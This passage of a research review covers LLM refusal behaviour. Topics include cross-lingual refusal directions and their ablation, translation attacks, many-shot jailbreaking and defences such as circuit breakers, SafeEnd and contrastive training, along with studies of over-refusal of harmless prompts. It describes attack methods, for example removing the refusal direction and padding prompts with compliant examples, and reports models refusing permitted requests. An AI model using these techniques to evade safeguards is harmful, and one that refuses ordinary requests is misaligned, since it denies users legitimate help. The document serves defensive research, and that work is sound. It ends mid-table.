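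### One refusal direction for many languages

The strongest evidence for sharing comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and computed a refusal direction for each language:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

To remove refusal, they subtracted from every activation whatever part of it lay along r. Before this intervention, the models complied with the following shares of 572 harmful requests:

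| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Yoruba is the only one of the 14 languages with very little training data, and all three models did badly in it. But scarce data cannot explain all of the failures, because Llama also complied with a quarter or more of the requests in Japanese and Korean, which have plenty. The judge counted any answer that was not a refusal as compliance, so some of the Yoruba answers may have been useless to an attacker.

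Removing the English direction made the models comply with most harmful requests in every language. Removing a direction from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance close to or above 90% in all the languages where the models normally refused. So when a model refuses in German or Thai, it appears to use the same internal mechanism as in English.

Wang and colleagues think refusal fails more often outside English because the models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when points lie close to their own group and far from the other group. Llama's score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. But the score is a poor guide to Llama's safety, because it was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German even though Llama complied with more than 20 times as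 many Yoruba requests.

A second experiment gives better support. Wang and colleagues took the average difference between harmful requests that got through and those that the model refused. Adding this difference to refused requests got 20% to 70% of them through, and subtracting it from successful ones made the model refuse nearly all of them. They recommend separating harmful from harmless content more strongly inside the model, as contrastive training tries to do, but they did not test a defence.

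### Languages with very little data

A single language is thin evidence about rare languages in general, so Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen 2.5 14B:

| Language | Complied normally | English direction removed | English direction added | Silhouette score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
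| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% | 0.065 |

Belarusian is close to Russian, which probably helps the model refuse harmful requests in it. In Bashkir and Tajik the model hardly refused, but adding the English refusal direction cut compliance by about half. The model can therefore refuse in these languages, and the main problem seems to be that harmful requests seldom trigger a refusal. Adding the direction also makes the model more likely to refuse any request, including harmless ones, so it is not a defence.

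Reverse transfer mostly failed. When Ivanova removed the Bashkir direction, the model complied with only 5.9% of harmful English requests. When Ivanova removed the Tajik direction, it complied with 33.2%. Removing the Bashkir direction even lowered compliance in Bashkir, from 87.9% to 72.2%. A language in which the model rarely refuses does not seem to yield a usable refusal direction.

This may be partly because Ivanova used layer 30, which suited English, while the Bashkir signal most resembled the English one at about layers 35 to 40. The study also covers only one model, and native speakers did not check its machine translations.

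### Whether training in English is enough

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested the transfer of training itself. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal direction someone had already removed, then used DPO to restore refusal. One version trained on 2,889 pairs of refusals and harmful answers in English, another on the same number in each of 12 European languages. The test had 1,400 harmful requests per language. These are the average attack success rates:

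| Model and languages | Refusal removed | DPO in English | DPO in 12 languages | Meta's own training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, six high-resource | 59.8% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 8B, six lower-resource | 59.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| 70B, six high-resource | 67.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 70B, six lower-resource | 68.7% | 9.1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. The 70B results support this, since the model trained only in English still answered 19.8% of the harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. In the 8B results, however, English-only training used a twelfth of the data and still did better than 12-language training in the lower-resource languages.

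The language of the replies may explain the difference. After English-only training, the share of 8B replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the 70B model almost always replied in the user's language. The smaller model may have been safer because it switched to English, the language in which it had just learned to refuse. This would still protect against misuse, but it would not mean the model had learned to refuse in those four languages.

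The experiment probably overstates how easily safety training transfers across languages. Removing one direction leaves most of Meta's earlier safety training in the weights, so a little English data may have revived old refusals in other languages instead of teaching new ones. The "lower-resource" languages (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian) also have fairly plentiful language resources. On a common scale of these resources from 0 to 5, Polish scores 4, while Tajik and Bashkir score 1.

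Training the 8B model separately in each language produced the same asymmetry that Ivanova found with refusal directions. The model trained in English answered 6.2% of harmful requests in Latvian, while the model trained in Latvian answered 35.0% of those in English. Transfer was often better between related languages. For example, after training in Polish, attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time in Czech but 19.6% of the time in Latvian.

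Training in several languages does not guarantee protection in the rest. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) used multilingual training requests and reported these attack success rates after DPO:

| Model | Italian | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Javanese | Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.9% | 8.9% | 10.5% | 15.6% | 23.2% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9% | 9.2% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 6.7% | 53.3% |

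The study classes Bengali, Javanese and Swahili as low-resource languages, but only the harmful requests in Swahili still succeeded at a high rate. A second set of harmful requests showed the same pattern, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of the test. Developers apparently cannot infer that a model is safe in one low-resource language from its safety in another.

More targeted training may help. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) looked for the parts of a model that support safety in several languages at once and trained those. This carried safe behaviour from high-resource languages to others, and the trained model refused harmless requests about as often as the original.

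### Contrastive defences and translated requests

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers against a translation attack. They used Google Translate to put harmful requests into Mandarin, Italian, Ukrainian, Thai, Zulu and Guarani, then translated the answers back into English for the judge. Circuit breakers reduced attack success from 19.3% to 3.5% on Llama 3 8B and from 34.1% to 7.3% on Mistral 7B. The training examples were apparently in English, so this is good evidence that the defence carries over to at least some other languages.

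The result is weaker evidence about rare languages, because Zou and colleagues report a single figure for all six languages. If each language contributed equally, 3.5% overall could mean 21% in Guarani and zero in the other five. A low rate in Zulu or Guarani could also mean that the model wrote too poorly to be useful. Before the defence, Mistral gave harmful answers to 57.8% of plain English requests but only 34.1% of translated ones, so translation seems to have hurt the quality of the answers more than it helped the attacker evade refusal. With circuit breakers, the rates were 4.9% in English and 7.3% in translation. The defence was therefore less effective in other languages, though not by much on average.

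In their study of harmful mechanisms, Orgad and colleagues tested ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Pruning the weights needed for harmful answers reduced such answers in every language on all three models. Translation alone had produced few harmful answers even before pruning, so the researchers also added a jailbreak instruction in English, which made the attack much stronger. Pruning reduced the harmfulness of answers to this combined attack by more than 99%. This supports the idea behind circuit breakers, that harmful answers depend on the same internal mechanisms whatever the language of the request.

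For the triplet defence, Simko and colleagues measured whether training moves the internal representations of translated text as far as those of the original. They took 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, each with a request and an answer. They then translated each pair into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Ukrainian, and also made five copies with random capital letters. Their measure is the mean minimum distance ratio:

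MMDR = average over behaviours of [ minimum over altered versions a of d(h′_a, h_a) / d(h′, h) ]

Here h is the undefended model's representation of the original text and h′ is the defended model's. h_a and h′_a are the same two representations for an altered version, and d is a distance. If the defence moves the original's representation by 10 units and those of its altered versions by between 6 and 9, the ratio for that behaviour is 0.6, because the formula keeps only the version that moved least. An average of 1 would mean the defence typically moves even the least affected version as far as the original, while 0 would mean every behaviour has at least one version that the defence does not move at all.

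With ordinary straight-line (L2) distance, circuit breakers scored 0.63 and the triplet defence 0.80. The contrastive terms in the triplet loss explain only part of that gap. Simko and colleagues trained a version without those terms, which made it close to circuit breakers, and it scored 0.70. Most of the rise from 0.70 to 0.80 came from the term that gathers harmful texts together. The gap between 0.63 and 0.70 presumably comes from differences in data and training settings.

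The ratio does not directly measure whether attacks succeed. The defence could move a translated text far enough to stop a harmful answer even at a ratio of 0.6, and could fail to do so at 0.9 if it barely moves the original. The formula takes the minimum across translations and random capitalisation, so a low score could come entirely from the capitals. All five languages also have plenty of training data, so the test leaves out the languages in which models fail most.

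### Why translation differs from a change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion contrast the past-tense gap with earlier studies in which preference training in English generalised to other languages. They suggest that a concept has similar representations in different languages, while different tenses need distinct ones. A model must distinguish "how do people" from "how did people" to answer correctly, but the question's language often doesn't matter until the model writes the reply.

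This is plausible, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not compare the representations, and their results suggest that distinctness is not enough. The future tense also differs from the present, yet with 20 attempts per request, future-tense requests succeeded less often than past-tense ones, at 25% compared with 74% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 61% compared with 88% on GPT-4o. Putting a request in the past tense can turn it into a history question, which is often harmless, whereas translating a request for a bomb recipe does not change what the user is asking for.

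Refusal also does not carry over to every language better than it does to the past tense. Llama 3 8B complied with 27% of harmful requests when they were reworded as past-tense questions, even with 20 attempts at each, while Llama 3.1 8B complied with 29.2% of harmful requests in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. These figures are not directly comparable because the models, system prompts and judges differ.

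To fix the gap in other languages, developers can translate both harmful and harmless examples and keep the labels if the translations are good, because a faithful translation should nearly always get the same decision as the original. Putting a request in the past tense can change its meaning, so developers have to decide case by case whether the new question is still harmful.

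## Prompts filled with many examples of compliance

A many-shot attack can put examples of compliance before a harmful request and leave the request in plain English. A model that refuses the request without the examples may answer it after enough of them. The attack therefore tests whether the refusal boundary holds when the model can learn to comply from the prompt.

### Learning from the prompt

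In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For instance, if a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will translate it. Similarly, examples of compliance with harmful requests can lead the model to comply with a new one.

Early chat models could not accept prompts long enough to hold hundreds of examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the maximum prompt length grew from about 4,000 tokens, roughly a long essay, at the start of 2023 to a million or more a year later. Developers wanted models to be able to read whole books, but the longer prompts also made this attack possible.

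Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and other models of the time. On Claude 2.0 it failed completely with five examples and worked consistently with 256. The results followed a power law:

average of −log P(harmful answer) = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and a lower point on the curve means the harmful answer is more likely. C sets the starting point of the curve, α sets how fast the model learns from the examples, and K is a floor that more examples cannot lower. Harmless tasks such as trivia questions followed the same kind of curve, which suggests that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. A model that ignored its examples would be safer but much less useful.

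### What fine-tuning changed

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve as they trained models to be helpful and harmless, first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning. Both raised C, so a harmful answer became less likely at the start, but neither reduced α. Suppose that K is 0, C is 8 and α is 0.5, and that the harmful answer is a single word. The table shows the probability of that word, first for the original model and then for two imaginary defences:

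| Examples | Original model | C doubled | α halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03% | Under 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 4,096 | 88.2% | 77.9% | 36.8% |

Doubling C makes the attacker need 256 examples instead of 64 to reach 36.8%. Halving α instead raises the number to 4,096. The two defences look identical at 16 examples, so a test at a single length cannot show whether a defence has lowered α or only raised C.

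A delay may be enough if the service limits prompt length. But Anil and colleagues found that combining many-shot prompts with another kind of jailbreak lowered the starting point, which could cancel the delay.

They then trained the model against the attack, on harmless answers to prompts with up to ten harmful examples. This again moved the starting point but hardly changed the slope. Reinforcement learning, which penalised harmful answers as well as rewarding harmless ones, did no better. This form of contrast therefore did not stop the model from learning from the examples.

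The evidence supports their finding about fine-tuning, but only over a narrow range. In the supervised experiment, they trained the model on prompts with up to ten examples and tested it on prompts with up to 30, so it may have failed partly because the test prompts were longer than any it had trained on.

### Why a lower starting point only delays the attack

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, explain the curve by treating the model as if it were working out what kind of text it is reading. In simplified form:

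odds of compliance after n examples = starting odds × R^n

Each example is R times as likely in a text about a compliant assistant as in one about a refusing assistant. If R is 2 and the odds that the assistant is compliant start at 1 to 1,000, ten examples bring them to about even. If safety training cuts the starting odds to 1 to 1,000,000, the attacker needs about 20 examples.

This prediction is more pessimistic than the power law's because raising the starting point only adds a fixed number to the examples the attacker needs, whereas under the power law it multiplies the number needed. The two formulas fitted seven real models about equally well, so it is unclear from these data which is right.

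Arora and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version Meta trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The training lowered the starting odds of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the model still inferred with near certainty that the prompt called for it.

Their experiments on tiny models trained on artificial data include a rare comparison of DPO with supervised fine-tuning. Light supervised training mostly changed the starting odds. DPO changed more of what the models had learned about each kind of text, as a defence would need to do to flatten the curve. But DPO also made the models worse at the kind of text it was supposed to favour. The artificial data contained no harmful requests or refusals, so this is at most a hint that contrast could help.

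### Training on many-shot prompts

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a much better result from fine-tuning in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 texts. Some were many-shot prompts, with 8 to 65 examples of an assistant answering harmful questions or insulting the user, followed by a proper answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples.

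They also tested a simpler measure, in which the service strips out the special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, so that an attacker has to imitate them. These are the shares of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate after the longest prompts, which had 28 examples in one set and 48 in the others:

| Test set | No defence | Markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
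| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests, training source | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Fine-tuning protected the model against harmful requests from two sources that were absent from training. It also weakened the effect of adding more examples of compliance to the prompt, which on some sets no longer made harmful answers more likely. The model could still learn a harmless task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

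Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked because half of the many-shot prompts used imitation markers. They report that without those markers, the protection did not extend beyond the training set. Prompt length may also matter, since their test prompts were no longer than their training prompts, while Anil and colleagues tested on prompts up to three times as long. Both explanations fit the view that refusals depend on the training data.

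The attack may also succeed again with more examples. On the first set, the curve still sloped slightly towards harmful answers, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 examples. Later researchers have run attacks with that many examples on the same model. Stripping the markers may also work less well on stronger models, because Llama 3.1 8B seems to have had trouble following a conversation with unfamiliar markers. When Anil and colleagues changed the format of the examples on Claude 2.0, the attack seemed to become more effective.

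Ackerman and Panickssery also tried steering, adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. The vector was either too weak to matter or strong enough to disrupt ordinary in-context learning too. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) may explain why. In its account, steering changes the starting odds of compliance and the examples then shift those odds, so a steering vector moves the curve of compliance against number of examples sideways without removing it. This is a reason to test activation consistency training on many-shot prompts, since Shah and colleagues found that much of its protection lay along a single direction.

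### Contrastive training without many-shot examples

The closest test of contrastive training against unseen many-shot prompts comes from Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They trained models on harmful requests, each with a harmless and a harmful answer, using this loss:

loss = −log P(harmless answer) − log(1 − P(harmful answer))

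As in DOOR, each answer has its own term. A stronger version adds latent adversarial training, with an adversary that alters the input vectors as well as the internal activations. A further term keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations close to the original. These are the results for Llama 3 8B against many-shot prompts combined with GCG suffixes:

| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU accuracy |
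| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's safety training only | 16.5% | 100% | 63.8% |
| With the contrastive loss | 3.3% | 100% | 63.9% |
| With the adversary as well | 0.0% | 99.8% | 61.3% |

Because the safety examples contained no many-shot prompts, this result supports the view that separating harmful from harmless answers can generalise. The harmless requests resembled the harmful ones in style, so the model had not simply learned to refuse anything that looked suspicious.

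However, Sheshadri and colleagues did not train a version without the second term, so the gain may come from more refusal training rather than from the contrast. They also report one success rate per model instead of showing how success changes with the number of examples, so the attack might succeed again with more examples. Resistance to the suffix could also account for part of the improvement. The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. For the original Llama 2 7B Chat, it was 20.8% with the StrongREJECT judge and 94.9% with the HarmBench judge.

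*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes MUSE as a comparison method. MUSE uses DPO to make models safer in multi-turn conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 25.0% on HarmBench requests and from 74.8% to 29.5% on AdvBench requests. Training for multi-turn conversations therefore gave partial protection against many-shot prompts. But refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 9.0% to 28.0%, so some of the protection may come from general caution.

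No published study seems to have tested the best-known contrastive defences (circuit breakers, the triplet defence and X-Boundary) against many-shot prompts.

Prompts filled with many examples of compliance may well get past contrastive safety training. Chen and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B represented one harmful request as they put more examples in front of it. After one example, the representation lay among those of other harmful requests. It moved steadily with more examples, and after 16 it lay among those of harmless requests. Circuit breakers act on the answer rather than the request, but many-shot prompts may make that look harmless too, as earlier conversation did in tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Latent adversarial training may help because it makes the model refuse even when an adversary has shifted its internal state.

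Shallow alignment explains only part of the attack. Unlike prefilling, a many-shot prompt supplies none of the answer. Its examples contain complete harmful answers, so they can raise the probability of both a compliant opening and the harmful text that follows. A model trained to stop midway would have to resist that influence at every token. Training with DeRTa did achieve this on a related attack, the cipher prompts with harmful examples.

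### SafeEnd and the effect of one refusal

Chen and colleagues' own defence, SafeEnd, involves no training. The service adds one fixed exchange after the user's request, consisting of a harmful question and a refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, they report that this cut average attack success from 76.7% to 2.8% with 32 examples. The average covers four attacks on two sets of requests, and two of the four are multi-turn attacks. These are the results on HarmBench requests:

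| Attack | No defence | MUSE | SafeEnd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic many-shot | 63.5% | 25.0% | 4.2% |
| Strengthened many-shot | 68.0% | 27.0% | 4.5% |
| Crescendo | 77.0% | 31.0% | 0.0% |
| X-Teaming | 60.0% | 24.5% | 0.0% |

The paper gives an average of 2.8% for SafeEnd, but the eight individual results average 2.3%. It also gives 63.5% for basic many-shot attacks as the result for 32 examples in one place and as the peak, reached at 64, in another. These discrepancies are fairly unimportant given the size of the improvement. SafeEnd kept the success rate of many-shot attacks at about 4% or less with up to 256 examples, and refusals of safe XSTest prompts barely changed, rising from 9.0% to 9.2%.

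Chen and colleagues explain the result by comparing in-context learning to fine-tuning. They argue that each harmful example shifts the model's activations roughly as a small training step on that example would. A refusal then shifts them in the opposite direction, and one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has made the model respond strongly to refusals.

This cannot be the whole explanation. Their formula adds up the effects of the examples, so their order should not matter, but the refusal's position made a large difference. Basic many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Llama also processes text from left to right, so an exchange placed after the request cannot change how the model represents the request, only what it computes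 afterwards.

A simpler explanation is that the model has just read a refusal when it starts to write. That would work like prefilling in reverse, as when Qi and colleagues began base models' responses with a refusal. Anil and colleagues' results also suggest that position matters. Refusals placed before a 205-example attack reduced its success only from 61% to 54%, while warnings placed both before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%.

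SafeEnd shows that a model can still refuse after reading many harmful examples, but not that it would withstand an adaptive attacker. Crescendo and X-Teaming adjust to the model's replies, but neither was designed to overcome the added refusal exchange. Chen and colleagues report no attack designed to do so, and they call for tests with more adaptive adversaries. The added exchange is the same for every request, so an attacker who learned of it could optimise the rest of the prompt against it. Anyone running an open model could also omit the exchange.

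## Whether a low attack rate comes from telling requests apart or from refusing more

A defence can lower the attack success rate by making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or by making it refuse more requests that look suspicious. The over-refusal rate helps show which has happened.

To see the difference, suppose a language model gives each request a harm score and refuses any request that scores above a threshold t. Scores for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones form a bell curve centred on 0, and scores for disguised harmful requests form one centred on d. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Then:

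attack success rate = Φ(t − d)

over-refusal rate = 1 − Φ(t)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table compares a model with two possible defences:

| | Separation d | Threshold t | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2 | 1.36 | 26% | 9% |
| Defence A | 2 | 0.36 | 5% | 36% |
| Defence B | 3 | 1.36 | 5% | 9% |

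Defence A only lowers the threshold, while defence B keeps the threshold and moves the two groups of scores further apart. Their attack success rates are equal, but defence A refuses four times as many harmless requests.

The same formulas give a rough estimate of the separation from any published pair of rates:

d = Φ⁻¹(1 − attack success rate) + Φ⁻¹(1 − over-refusal rate)

Real scores don't form neat bell curves, and a model can give a harmless answer to a harmful request without refusing, so small differences in d mean little.

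### Two defences with the same attack rate

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained two such defences. They had Llama 3 8B answer thousands of jailbreak prompts 64 times each, and kept the prompts that sometimes but not always produced harmful answers. They then fine-tuned the model on the half that succeeded most often, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers. For a second version, they alternated these prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The last column gives the separation implied by the two columns before it:

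| Training | Openly harmful requests that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused | Implied separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 1.1% | 11.5% | 22.4% | 2.0 |
| Jailbreaks only | 0.1% | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.0 |
| Jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 0.1% | 5.1% | 49.0% | 1.7 |

The two trained versions tie on openly harmful requests, but the first refuses more jailbreak-like prompts. If a service received 10,000 such prompts, 100 of them harmful, the first version would stop about 98 of the harmful prompts and refuse about 8,300 harmless ones. The second would stop about 95 and refuse about 4,850. The first version would therefore stop about three more attacks and refuse about 3,450 more harmless prompts.

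Neither trained version separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts better than the original model did. Training on jailbreaks alone roughly halved the separation, so the fall in attack success seems to come entirely from refusing more. Adding the harmless prompts restored most of the separation. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern.

Ordinary ability tests can miss an increase in refusals of harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes two defences that refused fewer than 1% of questions about science, mathematics and coding, but raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts by 8 and 16 percentage points. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares many defences. The most cautious often refused more harmless prompts than the others did, and the one that refused the fewest harmless prompts was also less effective at blocking harmful ones.

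### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind X-Boundary, looked for the cause in the training process in their ICLR paper *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. As training went on, the models refused more toxic prompts and more "seemingly toxic" ones, their term for boundary-safe prompts. By the time the larger models handled over 90% of harmful prompts safely, they also refused more than 20% of the seemingly toxic ones. The smallest model's probability of refusing an ordinary question reached about 10% for part of the training.

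The explanation starts from what one training step does. The step moves the model's weights along the gradient for the training prompt x, and the effect on another prompt x′ depends on how closely the two gradients align:

change in refusal score of x′ ≈ η × [g(x′) · g(x)]

Here g is the gradient of the refusal score with respect to the weights, and η is the step size. In a model with only two weights, g might be (3, 4) for a toxic prompt and (4, 3) for a harmless lookalike. The dot product of the toxic prompt's gradient with itself is 25, and with the lookalike's gradient it is 24, so training on the toxic prompt raises the lookalike's refusal score 96% as fast as the toxic prompt's. If the lookalike's gradient were (4, −3), the dot product would be zero and the step would not change the lookalike's score.

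Lu and colleagues measured this similarity on 25 toxic, 25 seemingly toxic and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts was high at the start and stayed high throughout ordinary safety training. So this training teaches the model to refuse without teaching it to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

In a March 2026 study, Xue and colleagues identified the wording that causes refusals. They define a refusal trigger as whatever remains of a harmful training request once the harmful part is removed. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video includes harmless elements such as creating a video, endorsing a product and the words "can you help me". Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so these elements also become cues for refusal.

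Like the paraphrase experiments, the internal representations of a fine-tuned Llama 2 support the gradient account. The ordinary user questions that the model refused were represented closer to the triggers than the questions it answered. This is only a correlation, but it fits the account because prompts that share many elements are likely to have similar gradients.

### Contrastive refinement before safety training

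Lu and colleagues' remedy, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), adds a stage before ordinary safety training. They first train the model to represent 500 toxic prompts and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest differently at a middle layer, with all later layers frozen. The safety training that follows uses different toxic prompts.

The contrastive stage uses circle loss, which compares representations by cosine similarity. It pulls together two prompts from the same set if their similarity is below 0.75, and pushes apart two prompts from different sets if their similarity s is above 0.25. Each such mixed pair contributes this term to the loss:

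exp[16 × (s − 0.25)²]

A pair with a similarity of 0.85 contributes about 317, while one at 0.35 contributes about 1.2, so training concentrates on the pairs the model confuses most. The whole stage takes less than a minute of GPU time.

Lu and colleagues try to prove that separating the representations also reduces the gradient similarity. Their proof shows that the product of two gradient sizes is at most a certain average, and that this average is at least as large as the similarity between the representations. These two facts don't imply the proof's conclusion that the product is at most that similarity. Their measurements support the claim better, since the gradient similarity between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts fell substantially after the contrastive stage. However, those seemingly toxic prompts came from XSTest, and the contrastive stage had trained on all of XSTest's safe prompts.

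The results on unfamiliar benchmarks are more convincing. The first five columns give the share of harmless prompts that Llama 3 8B answered, and only XSTest overlaps with the training data:

| Training | XSTest | CoCoNot | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | Harmful prompts handled safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety training | 79% | 94% | 59% | 89% | 85% | 93% |
| With the 250 harmless prompts added | 84% | 96% | 59% | 87% | 85% | 91% |
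| With the contrastive stage first | 93% | 99% | 85% | 92% | 90% | 91% |

Adding the harmless prompts to ordinary training (second row) barely helped on the other benchmarks, while using them in the contrastive stage raised the share of OR-Bench prompts answered from 59% to 85%. The contrast therefore seems to matter, not only the data. But the contrastive stage also gave those prompts much more weight, because ordinary training mixed them with 21,000 other examples.

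On OR-Bench, these rates imply that the separation rose from about 1.7 to 2.4, mostly through fewer refusals. Safety on harmful prompts stayed about the same for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it rose from 72% to 81%, and the share of harmless prompts answered also rose on all five benchmarks. The gains came with some loss of knowledge. For example, Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%.

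Lu and colleagues tested safety on 938 harmful prompts from AdvBench and four other collections. The paper says these cover common jailbreak prompts, but the researchers did not run any jailbreak attacks; they added no suffixes, personas, prefilled answers or earlier conversation. DCR's results are therefore good evidence that contrastive training can reduce over-refusal, but almost no evidence about how it handles unseen attacks.

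### Pairs on either side of the boundary

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues studied a narrower boundary in *Safety for Whom?* (September 2026). They wanted Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. In one pair of prompts, the harmless one asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the force acted maliciously.

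In one version, training on refusals alone raised refusal of the targeted political requests from 9.47% to 84.75% and cut unsafe answers on three general benchmarks from 26.26% to 0.14%. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts also rose from 2% to 74%, so the drop in unsafe answers mostly reflects greater caution in general rather than transfer from politics to other kinds of harm.

Adding about 5,000 harmless prompts from the pairs made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, beyond simply making it refuse less. One loss trains the model to refuse harmful prompts, and another keeps its predictions on harmless prompts close to those of the original model. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, and refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model therefore wrongly refused about 443 fewer prompts and wrongly answered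 about 64 more. The implied separation between harmful and harmless prompts rose from 1.8 to 2.9.

These pairs differ only mildly from the training data, although López-Ávila and colleagues call them out-of-distribution. The source prompts came from an earlier version of the same generator, covered different political subtopics and were not controlled for length. None of the pairs required the model to recognise political manipulation inside a jailbreak.

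A second comparison shows how local the improvement was. It started from models that had already trained on refusals and general harmless instructions, then added the paired harmless prompts:

| Test | Qwen3 8B, without pairs | Qwen3 8B, with pairs | R1-distilled Qwen 7B, without pairs | R1-distilled Qwen 7B, with pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful half of new pairs refused | 90.6% | 87.8% | 85.3% | 81.0% |
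| Harmless half of new pairs refused | 53.0% | 4.6% | 82.0% | 28.7% |
| Unsafe answers on general benchmarks | 18.5% | 18.2% | 45.5% | 44.0% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 13.2% | 13.2% | 18.0% | 19.2% |

The pairs made the model much better at telling political requests apart but hardly changed anything else. One of the three general benchmarks, WildJailbreak, contains disguised requests, so a general gain in robustness should have had some effect on the benchmarks' average. The XSTest row also shows that telling requests apart better in one area doesn't automatically reduce over-refusal in another.

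### Covering many kinds of harm with little data

In November 2026, Li, Yu and colleagues tested both jailbreaks and over-refusal in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. Their dataset, Less is Safer (LIS), has 1,200 harmful prompts with safe answers and 1,200 harmless prompts that look harmful.

To choose the harmful prompts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret, such as one for financial fraud. They scored each feature by how much more often safety prompts activate it than ordinary prompts do:

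score = log[p / (1 − p)] − log[q / (1 − q)]

Here p is the share of safety prompts that activate the feature, and q is the share of ordinary prompts that do. The selection method then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new positive-scoring features per word. For the harmless half, one language model rewrote prompts until a guard model flagged them, while another checked that they were still harmless. An annotator accepted 91% of a sample of 200 prompts.

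Li and colleagues compared LIS with two much larger datasets. The separation in the last column comes from the averages over all their safety and over-refusal tests:

| Model and training data | S-Eval jailbreaks | SALAD-Bench jailbreaks | XSTest refused | Average over-refusal | Implied separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
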